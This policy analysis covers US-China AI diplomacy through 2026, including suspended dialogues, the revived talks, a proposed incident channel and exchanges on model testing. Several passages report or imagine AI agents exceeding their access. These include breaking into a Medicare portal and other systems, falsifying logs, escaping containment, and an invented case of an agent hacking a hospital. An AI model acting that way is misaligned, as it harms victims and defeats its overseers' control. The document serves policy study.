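The change of administration explains only part of the delay. More than 28 months passed between the Geneva meeting and the AI talks in New York in September 2026, and Biden was still president for the first eight.

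### What happened to other channels

The AI talks lapsed, whereas China deliberately suspended several other dialogues during these years. Those suspensions are a better guide to what Beijing does when it is angry.

On 5 August 2022, three days after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi arrived in Taiwan, China announced eight countermeasures, listed in its Foreign Ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled three sets of military talks: between theater commanders, on defense policy, and on safety at sea. It suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants.

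Climate contacts resumed first. John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, the two countries' climate envoys, met in Beijing in July 2023 and again in California that November, according to Science|Business' *Xi-Biden summit resumes research and technology collaboration*. Most other contacts did not restart until the Woodside summit, where the presidents set up a working group on drugs and agreed to resume military talks.

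The military channels then reopened one at a time. The countries' top officers spoke by video on 21 December 2023, their first conversation in more than a year (Axios, *U.S. and China military leaders speak for the first time*, 2023). The defense policy talks resumed in January 2024. Officers responsible for safety at sea met in Honolulu in April, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) linked that meeting to the presidents' agreement. Sullivan and Wang were still arranging a video call between the theater commanders in August 2024, nine months after Woodside.

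The two militaries went without these regular safety talks even as an accident was becoming more likely. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade, according to Joint Base San Antonio.

The second suspension halted talks on nuclear arms control. The two governments had met on 6 November 2023 for their first formal dialogue on arms control in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. On 17 July 2024 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. Washington had approved four arms packages since December, worth about $1 billion in total, according to Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024). Lin said talks could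 continue if the United States respected China's "core interests".

Taiwan may not have been the only reason. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024), Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists points to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial meetings between American and Chinese arms control experts. If Kulacki is right, the arms sales gave Beijing an opportunity to leave talks it already found unrewarding. An AI dialogue that achieves little would be vulnerable in the same way.

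Nuclear contacts resumed in 2026, after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired and the US began pressing for a broader one. In February a US official said an American delegation would meet the Chinese in Geneva, according to Reuters' *Official* (2026), although China's disarmament ambassador had ruled out joining new negotiations with the US and Russia at that stage. By September the two sides had also talked in New York and Casablanca, according to *WSJ*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report by the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva. They were discussing ways to reduce risks and verify claims, but were not trying to write an arms control agreement. In October the Trump administration was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

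China's original complaint had eased somewhat by then. In May Trump said he was holding back a large arms package for Taiwan and called it "a very good negotiating chip", according to Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). The remark came after the February contacts, so it cannot explain how they began. But the delay may have made it easier for Beijing to continue them.

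| Channel | Trigger | Length of break | What preceded its return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | At most 11 months | Meetings between the climate envoys |
| Drugs | Pelosi's visit | 15 months | Woodside |
| Defense policy | Pelosi's visit | 17 months | Woodside |
| Safety at sea | Pelosi's visit | 20 months | Woodside |
| Nuclear arms control | Taiwan arms sales, July 2024 | About 19 months, then informal contacts | American pressure for a new treaty |
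| AI | No announced break; US loss of interest after January 2025 | 28 months between rounds | The Beijing summit of May 2026 |

For the channels that China cut off, the gaps in the table start at the announcement. The actual gaps between meetings were longer, because some of the talks were already infrequent. The defense policy talks had last taken place in September 2021, 28 months before they resumed.

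### Taiwan, chips and changes of president

China suspended talks twice, both times over Taiwan. Beijing objected to American technology controls throughout the period but did not break off AI talks over them. It brought them up at Geneva and still agreed to another round. In Lima, Xi named China's "development right" as one of four red lines, alongside Taiwan, and complained about the controls in the same meeting that produced the nuclear statement. This suggests that a crisis over Taiwan is more likely to end the talks than a new chip rule is.

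Disputes over Taiwan have only weakly tested the AI talks. Beijing agreed to a second round of AI talks six weeks after it suspended the nuclear talks over Taiwan, so it did not extend that dispute to AI. But the agreement set no date for the meeting, which made it easy to keep. China has not yet had to decide whether to send officials to a scheduled AI meeting during a serious Taiwan crisis.

The record on recovery is more encouraging. Most of the channels that China cut off in 2022 were working again within two years or so, in large part because of the presidents' meeting at Woodside. Some then settled back into a routine. Defense policy officials met again in September 2024, eight months after their talks resumed, according to ABC News' *US-China military leaders hold routine talks to discuss South China Sea tensions*. But those channels had an established schedule and offices in both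 militaries to return to, while the AI dialogue had met only once and had neither.

These lessons rest on very few cases. The eight measures of August 2022 were a single decision, and a single summit restored several of the channels, so the individual measures and restorations should not count as separate examples. That leaves two Chinese suspensions and one American loss of interest, all while Xi was in power. The AI dialogue has been through only one change of American president and did not continue afterwards, and the next change is due in January 2029.

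## What revived the talks in 2026, and what has been agreed

When Xi mentioned AI to Trump at Busan in October 2025, the American side did not acknowledge it. Seven months later, Trump's officials announced AI talks. The usual explanation is Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026.

### Mythos and the change in Washington

Before Mythos, American officials who disliked the idea of AI safety could dismiss it as vague principle or a pretext for international regulation. Mythos made that harder because it could find ways into computer systems. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of short comments by specialists on the May summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Mythos turned "abstract, feel-good governance language" into a tougher discussion of cyber vulnerabilities.

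Mythos also gave Washington a reason to talk to China in particular. Anthropic could keep its own model from the public, but it could not stop another company from building one with the same skills. The first Chinese model to match it might well be open-weight, so anyone could download it for free. In line with this worry, Bessent told CNBC in May that the two governments would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

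Lee thinks Beijing's attitude changed too, from suspecting that Mythos was American hype to fearing that Chinese networks would be vulnerable to tools only American firms had.

The evidence that Mythos changed minds in Washington is mostly its timing and the judgement of outside specialists. Lee says only that it "at least partly" drove the momentum before the summit. Both governments also wanted something to announce in Beijing, but they had wanted that at Busan too, and that meeting produced nothing on AI. Mythos is therefore a likelier explanation for when the talks revived, although half a year of trade truce may also have improved relations.

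Later events kept attention on the subject. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, and by November a growing number of US technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The US administration now wanted to discuss particular dangers with China, but it remained hostile to international rules. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Nothing the two governments have since agreed resembles the most generous idea in the DigiChina collection, Paul Triolo's suggestion that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" so that it could use such models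 to defend its infrastructure.

### May: an agreement to talk

*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither side's readout of the Beijing summit explicitly mentioned technology issues. The public learned of the agreement from interviews. Bessent spoke to CNBC on 14 May, while Trump was still in Beijing. Trump then told reporters on Air Force One that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails, which The Next Web interpreted as more a procedural signal than a policy announcement. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan on 19 May.

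The two governments described different purposes. Bessent wanted to control who could get powerful models. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the countries should work together on the "development and governance of AI" and make it serve human progress. Bessent's aim would have been much harder for China to meet, because a lab that publishes its weights cannot control who uses them. If Washington had insisted on it, the first round could easily have become an argument about open-weight models.

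Four months passed before the two sides met. Reuters reported on 21 July that they were planning an AI dialogue, and Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda when Xi visited Washington. Neither government mentioned intellectual property, which would have brought in the dispute over distillation, in what it later published about the AI dialogue.

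### September: New York, then Washington

Bessent and He Lifeng met on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that the talks were expected to last all day. The talks were the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and covered AI, tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. The Commerce Ministry's summary, as Global Times reported it, mentions the AI dialogue last, in a single sentence that doesn't describe what anyone said.

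UDN reports that the delegations discussed AI's risks and public benefits, agreed to set up a channel for major incidents, and planned another round before the end of the year. Bessent had focused on the channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Stan adds that the American side had proposed the alert system. If these accounts are right, the main AI result of the Washington summit began as an American proposal, and the trade negotiators had agreed to it in principle before Xi arrived.

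That work led to an announcement by the two presidents during Xi's state visit from 23 to 25 September. Both governments listed a continuing dialogue and an incident channel, but neither defined an incident. CBS News saw no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, but the analysts it cited valued the new working groups, which might keep disputes from escalating.

Beijing avoided endorsing or denying the American claim that the two presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the name. When asked about it, the Foreign Ministry said China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

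### November: a speech, a summit and an interview

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to try to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". They would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

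These aims are easier to share than the one he gave in May. Keeping models away from non-state actors would require China to restrict what its companies publish, whereas comparing tests and avoiding misunderstandings would leave each country free to release what it likes. The new aims make a productive meeting more likely, but they do less to address the danger that apparently led Washington to negotiate.

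Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The only detailed official account is Chinese. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement. The only agreement it reports is to draw up an "action plan" for a stable relationship. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a news analysis published by bdnews24, notes that Beijing gave no details or timetable for the plan.

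The American account comes from a White House press conference the next day, where Trump said super intelligence (SI) "may be too super", and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. In September he had been reluctant to add any, for fear of losing the American lead. He still had that concern, since he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the newspaper that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage.

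Bessent was more specific on CNBC the same day. He said the presidents had agreed that AI should not conduct major military operations on its own and that, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* worded it, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions".

Those are two different rules. The first would cover every military decision involving AI, including a drone's choice of target or a supply officer's choice of route. The second would cover only large operations and might allow extensive automation within them. TechRadar points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement would be enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

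Bessent's statement is also the only source for the agreement, and VOA found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The two presidents did put other military matters in writing that day. They and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The two presidents may not have had time to draft a sentence on military AI, or one side may not have wanted it in print.

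### The texts side by side

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks, May | Bessent: a "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | Foreign Ministry: an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI |
| Dialogue, September | The countries "established" an SI Dialogue on "risks and benefits" | They "agreed to establish" an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
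| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Basis of the relationship | May: "fairness and reciprocity". September: "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | November: "respect, fairness and reciprocity" |
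| AI at Shenzhen | Trump: "joint guardrails" | Xi: AI must always remain "under human control" |
| Military AI at Shenzhen | Bessent: humans involved in any military decisions | No mention |

The September entries come from the White House fact sheet, as The Korea Times quoted it, and from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Their descriptions of the dialogue and the channel are so similar that officials from the two countries probably agreed on the wording together. Both use the phrase "risks and benefits", which suits China because it has long wanted AI talks to cover development as well as danger. Neither mentions non-state actors, the concern Bessent put first in May.

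The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the fact sheet on the May summit, mentions fairness and reciprocity but not respect. By September the American text also included "respect", a word that Chinese officials regularly use when they object to technology restrictions. The addition is small but has some diplomatic meaning. Washington gave up nothing by making it, and Beijing can quote the word when the US next imposes restrictions.

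The November entries hardly match. "Joint guardrails" implies that the two governments will write something together, while Xi's sentence is a general principle that each government could apply on its own. That principle is broad enough to include Bessent's military rule, but it does not commit China's armed forces to anything. The Lima statement of 2024 was much firmer, because both governments published nearly the same sentence about nuclear weapons.

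One reason not to dismiss Bessent's account is that he also used a CNBC interview to announce the AI talks in May, and Beijing confirmed them within the week. This time, VOA had found no such confirmation by the following week. The two militaries don't seem to have taken up the military understanding either. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, spoke in Washington about military relations with China. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports his remarks and surveys recent military contacts, covering crisis communication, encounters at sea and a draft memorandum on preventing accidents, but does not mention AI. For now, the understanding is best treated as one participant's description of a conversation.

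### The round due on 27 November

UDN reported that the two sides had formally confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue. Their teams had been meeting in person and online to arrange the agenda, participants and topics. No available government statement or news report confirms that the round took place, names anyone who attended or describes a result.

The meeting may still have taken place despite the silence. China's Commerce Ministry took four days to announce the AI talks in New York. It took six to announce the first meeting of the Board of Trade, a body for bilateral trade in non-sensitive goods, held by video on 13 November. By 5 December, eight days had passed since the reported date of the AI round, two more than the Board of Trade delay.

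Officials may instead have counted the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. The Korea Times had read the September fact sheet that way, and Bessent said before he left that the summit would advance the dialogue. But Chinese coverage after the summit still treated the round as something to come. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column that the Chinese news outlet Caixin published on 24 November, described the next dialogue as due that month. (Abiri's own suggestion for the agenda was what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.)

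A third possibility is that the meeting was delayed because of trade. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China. The next day a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson asked the United States to return to "dialogue and consultations" and reserved the right to take "necessary measures", according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. The planned date, 27 November, was also the Friday after Thanksgiving, which would have been unusual for American officials. Only one source gives that date, so the two governments may never have settled on it.

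Other talks in the same channel went ahead. A new working group on agriculture held its first session in Beijing that week, and the Chinese side called the exchange candid and constructive, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*. Both governments were still meeting and publicising their meetings, so if the AI round did not happen, a general freeze in contact was not the reason.

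### What the trade channel does for the talks

AI entered the talks through the wider economic and trade consultations that Bessent and He lead. Earlier, according to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), when the presidents created the Board of Trade in May, they were making room to bargain over farm goods, energy and consumer products while keeping the hardest questions, including AI, "outside the room".

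This arrangement has some of what the Geneva talks lacked. The two sides had already held these consultations seven times before adding AI, so there is a schedule and a staff. Both delegation heads report to the presidents or to people close to them, and can get a decision quickly. Each country also wants something from the other on trade, so it has a reason to keep attending when the AI discussion is going badly. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, calls trade the "anchor" of the relationship.

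China's past behaviour also favours putthe AI dialogue under the trade consultations, since none of the dialogues it suspended over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024 was about trade. In a Taiwan crisis, China may be less likely to suspend an AI dialogue held there than one run by diplomats or soldiers. But Beijing chose the dialogues it suspended one by one, so it could drop the AI item and keep the rest of the trade consultations.

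A tariff dispute could stop the revived talks, though it would not have affected the Geneva talks. AI may also get less time than other topics. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times in Shenzhen that both sides might prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. Consistent with this, a meeting on agriculture was publicised in late November, but there was no word on AI. The AI dialogue also has no target comparable to the trade negotiators' deadlines for soybeans and tariffs.

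The trade channel therefore protects the talks better against being forgotten, as roughly happened after Geneva, than against a trade war. It is also poorly suited to the military understanding. A finance minister can announce that humans will control major operations, but the two defence ministries would have to write the rules, and neither runs this dialogue.

### The months ahead

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on it there will have to come from the two leaders' own meeting. Colby said on 1 December that the United States was not pursuing China's "strangulation", but three days later China was again complaining about American export controls, and it has proposed its own controls on Chinese AI tools that are capable of hacking, according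 to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). A published sentence on military AI, or a date for the next round of talks, would be modest but real progress.

The two governments extended the trade truce, which was due to lapse in November, by only two months, and it now ends on 10 January 2027. Beijing also has leverage from its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, to American buyers. It has suspended the ban only until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the suspension leaves the general licensing system in place. If the truce lapses, both sides could bring back restrictions within weeks, and the officials who would have to deal with the damage also run the AI dialogue.

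A new US Congress also takes office in early January, after midterm elections in which Trump's Republicans lost seats. Nothing in the AI agreements so far needs a vote, so the additional Democrats cannot block them directly. But lawmakers have been pressing for a tougher line on China, and they can hold hearings on chip smuggling or write export limits into law, which would prevent a president from relaxing them in a negotiation. Some Democrats also want much stronger AI safety measures than Trump does. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Such members might welcome talks with Beijing about AI's dangers while voting for chip controls that Beijing resents. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the election had not altered Trump's basic approach to China, but he said this before the new members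 took office.

The talks also depend heavily on the relationship between Trump and Xi. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." Colby also defends this "leader-to-leader relationship" as tremendously important. It probably helped the Shenzhen meeting go ahead despite the new chip rule. Others think the friendship mainly serves Beijing. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan said the summits had met Xi's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If that is the goal, an AI dialogue could last a long time without accomplishing much.

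On the American side, the dialogue also depends on Bessent. No other senior American official has shown as much interest in the AI talks, and a successor at the Treasury would inherit few written commitments.

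## How an incident channel and exchanges on testing would work

The incident channel is the most practical thing the US and China agreed on in September, but they have said very little about how it would work. They have not announced whether it is running, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report on a 5 December speech in which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for an AI hotline between the West and China. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they also have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

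Bessent has outlined a channel that would let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. This would require a government to volunteer bad news about one of its own companies, whereas governments usually use hotlines to ask what the other side is doing.

### From a company's logs to a foreign government

A warning has to get through five steps. A company notices that its system has done something it shouldn't have. The company tells an agency at home, and the agency decides whether the event is serious enough to tell the other country. Someone then sends a message to a named counterpart, who has to decide whether to believe it.

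Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Such rules exist only in part. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, describes two American state laws. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control and the theft of a model's weights, and New York's RAISE Act gives them about 72 hours to report. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) says that federal oversight is mostly voluntary and that some of this year's break-ins came to light only because the companies reported them. GCSP says Chinese frameworks also require rapid reporting of serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh think incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would set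 up the channel now because better rules could take too long.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The company detects the event | Labs review their own logs, sometimes months later | Labs do little voluntary testing for frontier risks |
| It reports at home | State laws in California and New York; mostly voluntary at federal level | Frameworks call for rapid reporting; the system is immature |
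| An agency applies a threshold | No agreed threshold; CAISI has expertise but little authority | No agreed threshold; the CAC has authority but is no specialist in frontier risk |
| A message goes to a counterpart | No contact point announced | No contact point announced |
| The receiver judges the message | No published procedure | No published procedure |

The usual model for such a channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Their staff work around the clock, sending short formatted notices about missiles and other matters covered by arms control agreements. Al-Sayed, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that those governments were reporting on their own weapons, so they had the information and understood it. A duty officer on an AI line could pass on only what a company had disclosed. Al-Sayed still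 sees some value in the format, because agreeing on what a notice must contain would force the United States and China to settle technical questions they have so far avoided.

### Where to set the threshold

Triolo expects a low threshold. He thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on events that cause grave physical damage or large economic losses, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. Melanie Sisson, who also spoke to VOA, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She would want both leaders told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

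Elmgren and Koh define an incident more narrowly than Triolo does. They would count only a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response", and they would handle attacks by the other state through different channels.

A high threshold would spare both governments frequent, embarrassing notices about minor intrusions. But they would have to wait for harm to occur, and by then the victim's government may have reached its own conclusion. Under Triolo's version, officials would get more practice and send the first message earlier, but every notice would reveal a software weakness to a rival. Sisson's division by cause is useful for deciding who should handle a case, but usually nobody knows the cause in the first hours.

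Her exception for nuclear systems is the easiest part to defend. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review allows for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks. Some military networks handle both nuclear and conventional operations, so a stray agent could enter one even if no one meant to threaten a nuclear force.

### An invented case: an agent in a Chinese hospital

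Suppose an American company is testing an agent and asks it to collect figures on surgical waiting times. A hospital in Chengdu publishes only some of the figures. Nobody has told the agent to break in, but it finds a flaw in the hospital's booking system, gets in, copies several tables and leaves a small test file on the server. Two days later the booking system crashes, and the hospital postpones operations.

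The company may not notice the intrusion for weeks, because this was one test among many. Even a prompt review could miss it if the agent falsified logs, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. The hospital may well find the intrusion first and trace it to servers in the United States. The first message on the channel would then be China demanding an explanation from officials in Washington who had never heard of the incident.

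Suppose instead that the company finds the problem on the second day. Its lawyers will want to establish the facts before anyone admits to breaking into a foreign hospital. If they decide the event counts as a loss of control under California's law, the company must report it, but to a state office that has no channel to Beijing.

Once the news reached Washington, CAISI's staff could read the agent's logs and work out what it did. Other agencies would probably want a say before anyone told China. Under Triolo's threshold, officials could send the notice as soon as someone confirmed the break-in. Under Chan's, they might wait for evidence of serious harm, which they would have to get from the hospital or the Chinese government.

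If the message then goes to the Foreign Ministry on a Saturday morning in Beijing, a diplomat must find a specialist who understands it, and the specialist must reach the hospital. Elmgren and Koh propose shortening this process by pairing diplomats with technical staff on both sides. In one version, the State Department would work with CAISI, and the Foreign Ministry with the CAC.

The Chinese official who reads the message is told that a private company's software broke into a hospital by accident. Washington would say the same if American spies had done it. The National Security Agency (NSA) is helping to assess frontier models and also conducts offensive cyber operations. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distill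 American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The official would have that accusation in mind when reading the message.

A good message would include details that the hospital could check, such as the time of entry, the flaw and the location of the test file. If the hospital's engineers find the file there, the account of the break-in becomes much more credible. Sending the message quickly would also help, because spies have little reason to reveal an intrusion that the victim hasn't noticed. But finding the file wouldn't show that the break-in was unintended, or that the agent did nothing else.

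Sending those details could put American hospitals at risk, since they may use the same software. Officials might delay the notice until someone has fixed the flaw. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

After the warning, the two sides could also help each other. According to Tsinghua CISS, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agent that escaped into Hugging Face.

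### The Medicare breach

News of a similar break-in took three months to reach the Australian prime minister's office, even though Australia is an American ally and had no reason to suspect an American attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents that the government gave parliament in November, and each delay can be dated from them. The dates are in Australian time.

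- 19 June: an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
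- 15 September: they confirm that the flaw is real.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials find out.

Up to 54 of those 92 days passed before OpenAI noticed. The company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The Australian government took the last nine days to pass the news upward. A hotline between governments would not have shortened the first 83 days unless OpenAI had told Washington sooner.

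Australia's own systems never detected the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Even after OpenAI admitted to the break-in by email, Australian staff had to work out whether the message was genuine. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the inbox OpenAI wrote to attracted hoaxes, and that the agency spent several days confirming that the flaw existed.

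The response may have been slow partly because the stakes were low. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and a company whose agent had shut down a hospital would presumably have alerted someone sooner. But the breach would have met Triolo's threshold, so a channel built to his design would have to handle cases like it. Companies would need a deadline for reporting to their own government, counted from the day they discover the event, though this would not help with the weeks before discovery.

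### How US-China crisis lines have performed

The two countries announced a secure presidential phone link in April 1998, according to War on the Rocks. A year later, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call about the Belgrade bombing. That is the closest precedent for the hospital case, because Washington was trying to explain its own mistake. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the hotline also went unanswered after the aircraft collision of April 2001.

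The defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined and later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The equipment worked and each side knew whom to call, so better procedures would not have helped.

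ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* quotes Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama, on two explanations she heard from Chinese officers. The officers saw that Washington wanted such arrangements, so they expected something in return. They also feared that safety procedures would encourage the Americans to take more risks. A commentary in China-US Focus says more generally that Washington concentrates on managing a crisis once it has begun, while Beijing wants the United States to stop provoking one.

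That objection is weaker for AI. American patrols near the Chinese coast are deliberate, and a hotline makes it safer for the United States to continue them, whereas nobody gains when an AI agent gets into a hospital's computer systems by accident. Beijing could still argue that a warning system lets American labs keep testing agents carelessly as long as they apologise afterwards. The other explanation fits this case better, because the United States proposed the channel and China may expect concessions in return for using it.

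Existing communication lines can be used for new subjects. The United States and Russia extended their nuclear centers to cyber incidents in 2013, and Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The article classes the AI channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. Such measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing the information about its forces that a European agreement called for.

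Regular use might make an AI line more reliable than the older ones. Elmgren and Koh want frequent non-emergency exchanges, run by civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to stop in a political dispute. Godek and Elmgren would add a joint review after each incident. If notices repeatedly proved accurate, officials would have some reason to believe the next one. Given the record, Beijing is unlikely to answer during a confrontation over Taiwan, but most AI incidents will probably happen at quieter times.

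Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel was easily achievable, but questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May that he had "very low expectations" of a hotline on which each government called the other as soon as something went wrong. He would put the effort into technical talks about testing instead.

### What testers could share

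MacCarthy and Schonander suggest starting with three dangers: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could catastrophically damage infrastructure. Besides comparing tests, specialists could discuss ways to reduce these dangers, such as keeping a model inside a closed environment while it works. Either side might also contact the other between meetings about an urgent development, so the incident channel would have people who already knew each other.

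Exchanges on testing are difficult because a test can also be used to train a model. To find out whether a model can hack, an evaluator collects programs with known flaws, gives the model tools and instructions that bring out its best performance, and writes software to score the results. A developer can use the same material to train a model to hack by rewarding it each time it succeeds. The instructions are also valuable on their own because they show how to get better performance from an existing model.

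Even the threshold for passing a test can reveal sensitive information. Under an executive order of June 2026, US security agencies are developing a benchmark to decide which models have advanced cyber abilities. The Asia Society reports that they will keep it classified, partly because a published threshold could reveal US offensive and defensive capabilities.

Sheehan accepts that learning to test for an ability may indirectly help a lab build it, and says specialists disagree about how much. He proposes sharing methods only at a high level. American testers could explain which dangers they look for, when they test during development and what they do after a bad result, without handing over the tasks, the scoring software or the instructions. A Chinese lab would learn how to organise a testing program but would have to write its own tests.

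Sheehan thinks the United States would gain because Chinese labs test so little for these dangers. Their models' abilities matter even if the labs stay behind. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, said that if Chinese labs are nine months behind, one of them will have a model like Mythos in nine months, and criminals anywhere might use it. Sheehan wants China to get better at the tests it runs for its own security, and isn't proposing joint tests.

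By his own account, however, complying with government rules leaves these labs little capacity for such tests. If so, they lack time and incentive more than knowledge, and American advice would change little unless Chinese regulators began to require the tests. The advice might therefore do more good if given to the regulators.

Access to the models is a harder problem. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system properly without using it, and in Washington that can sound like a request for American technology, according to the Asia Society. Trump told reporters in September that he was "not looking to open it up". Under that position, the two countries could share methods at a high level but couldn't run tests on each other's unreleased models.

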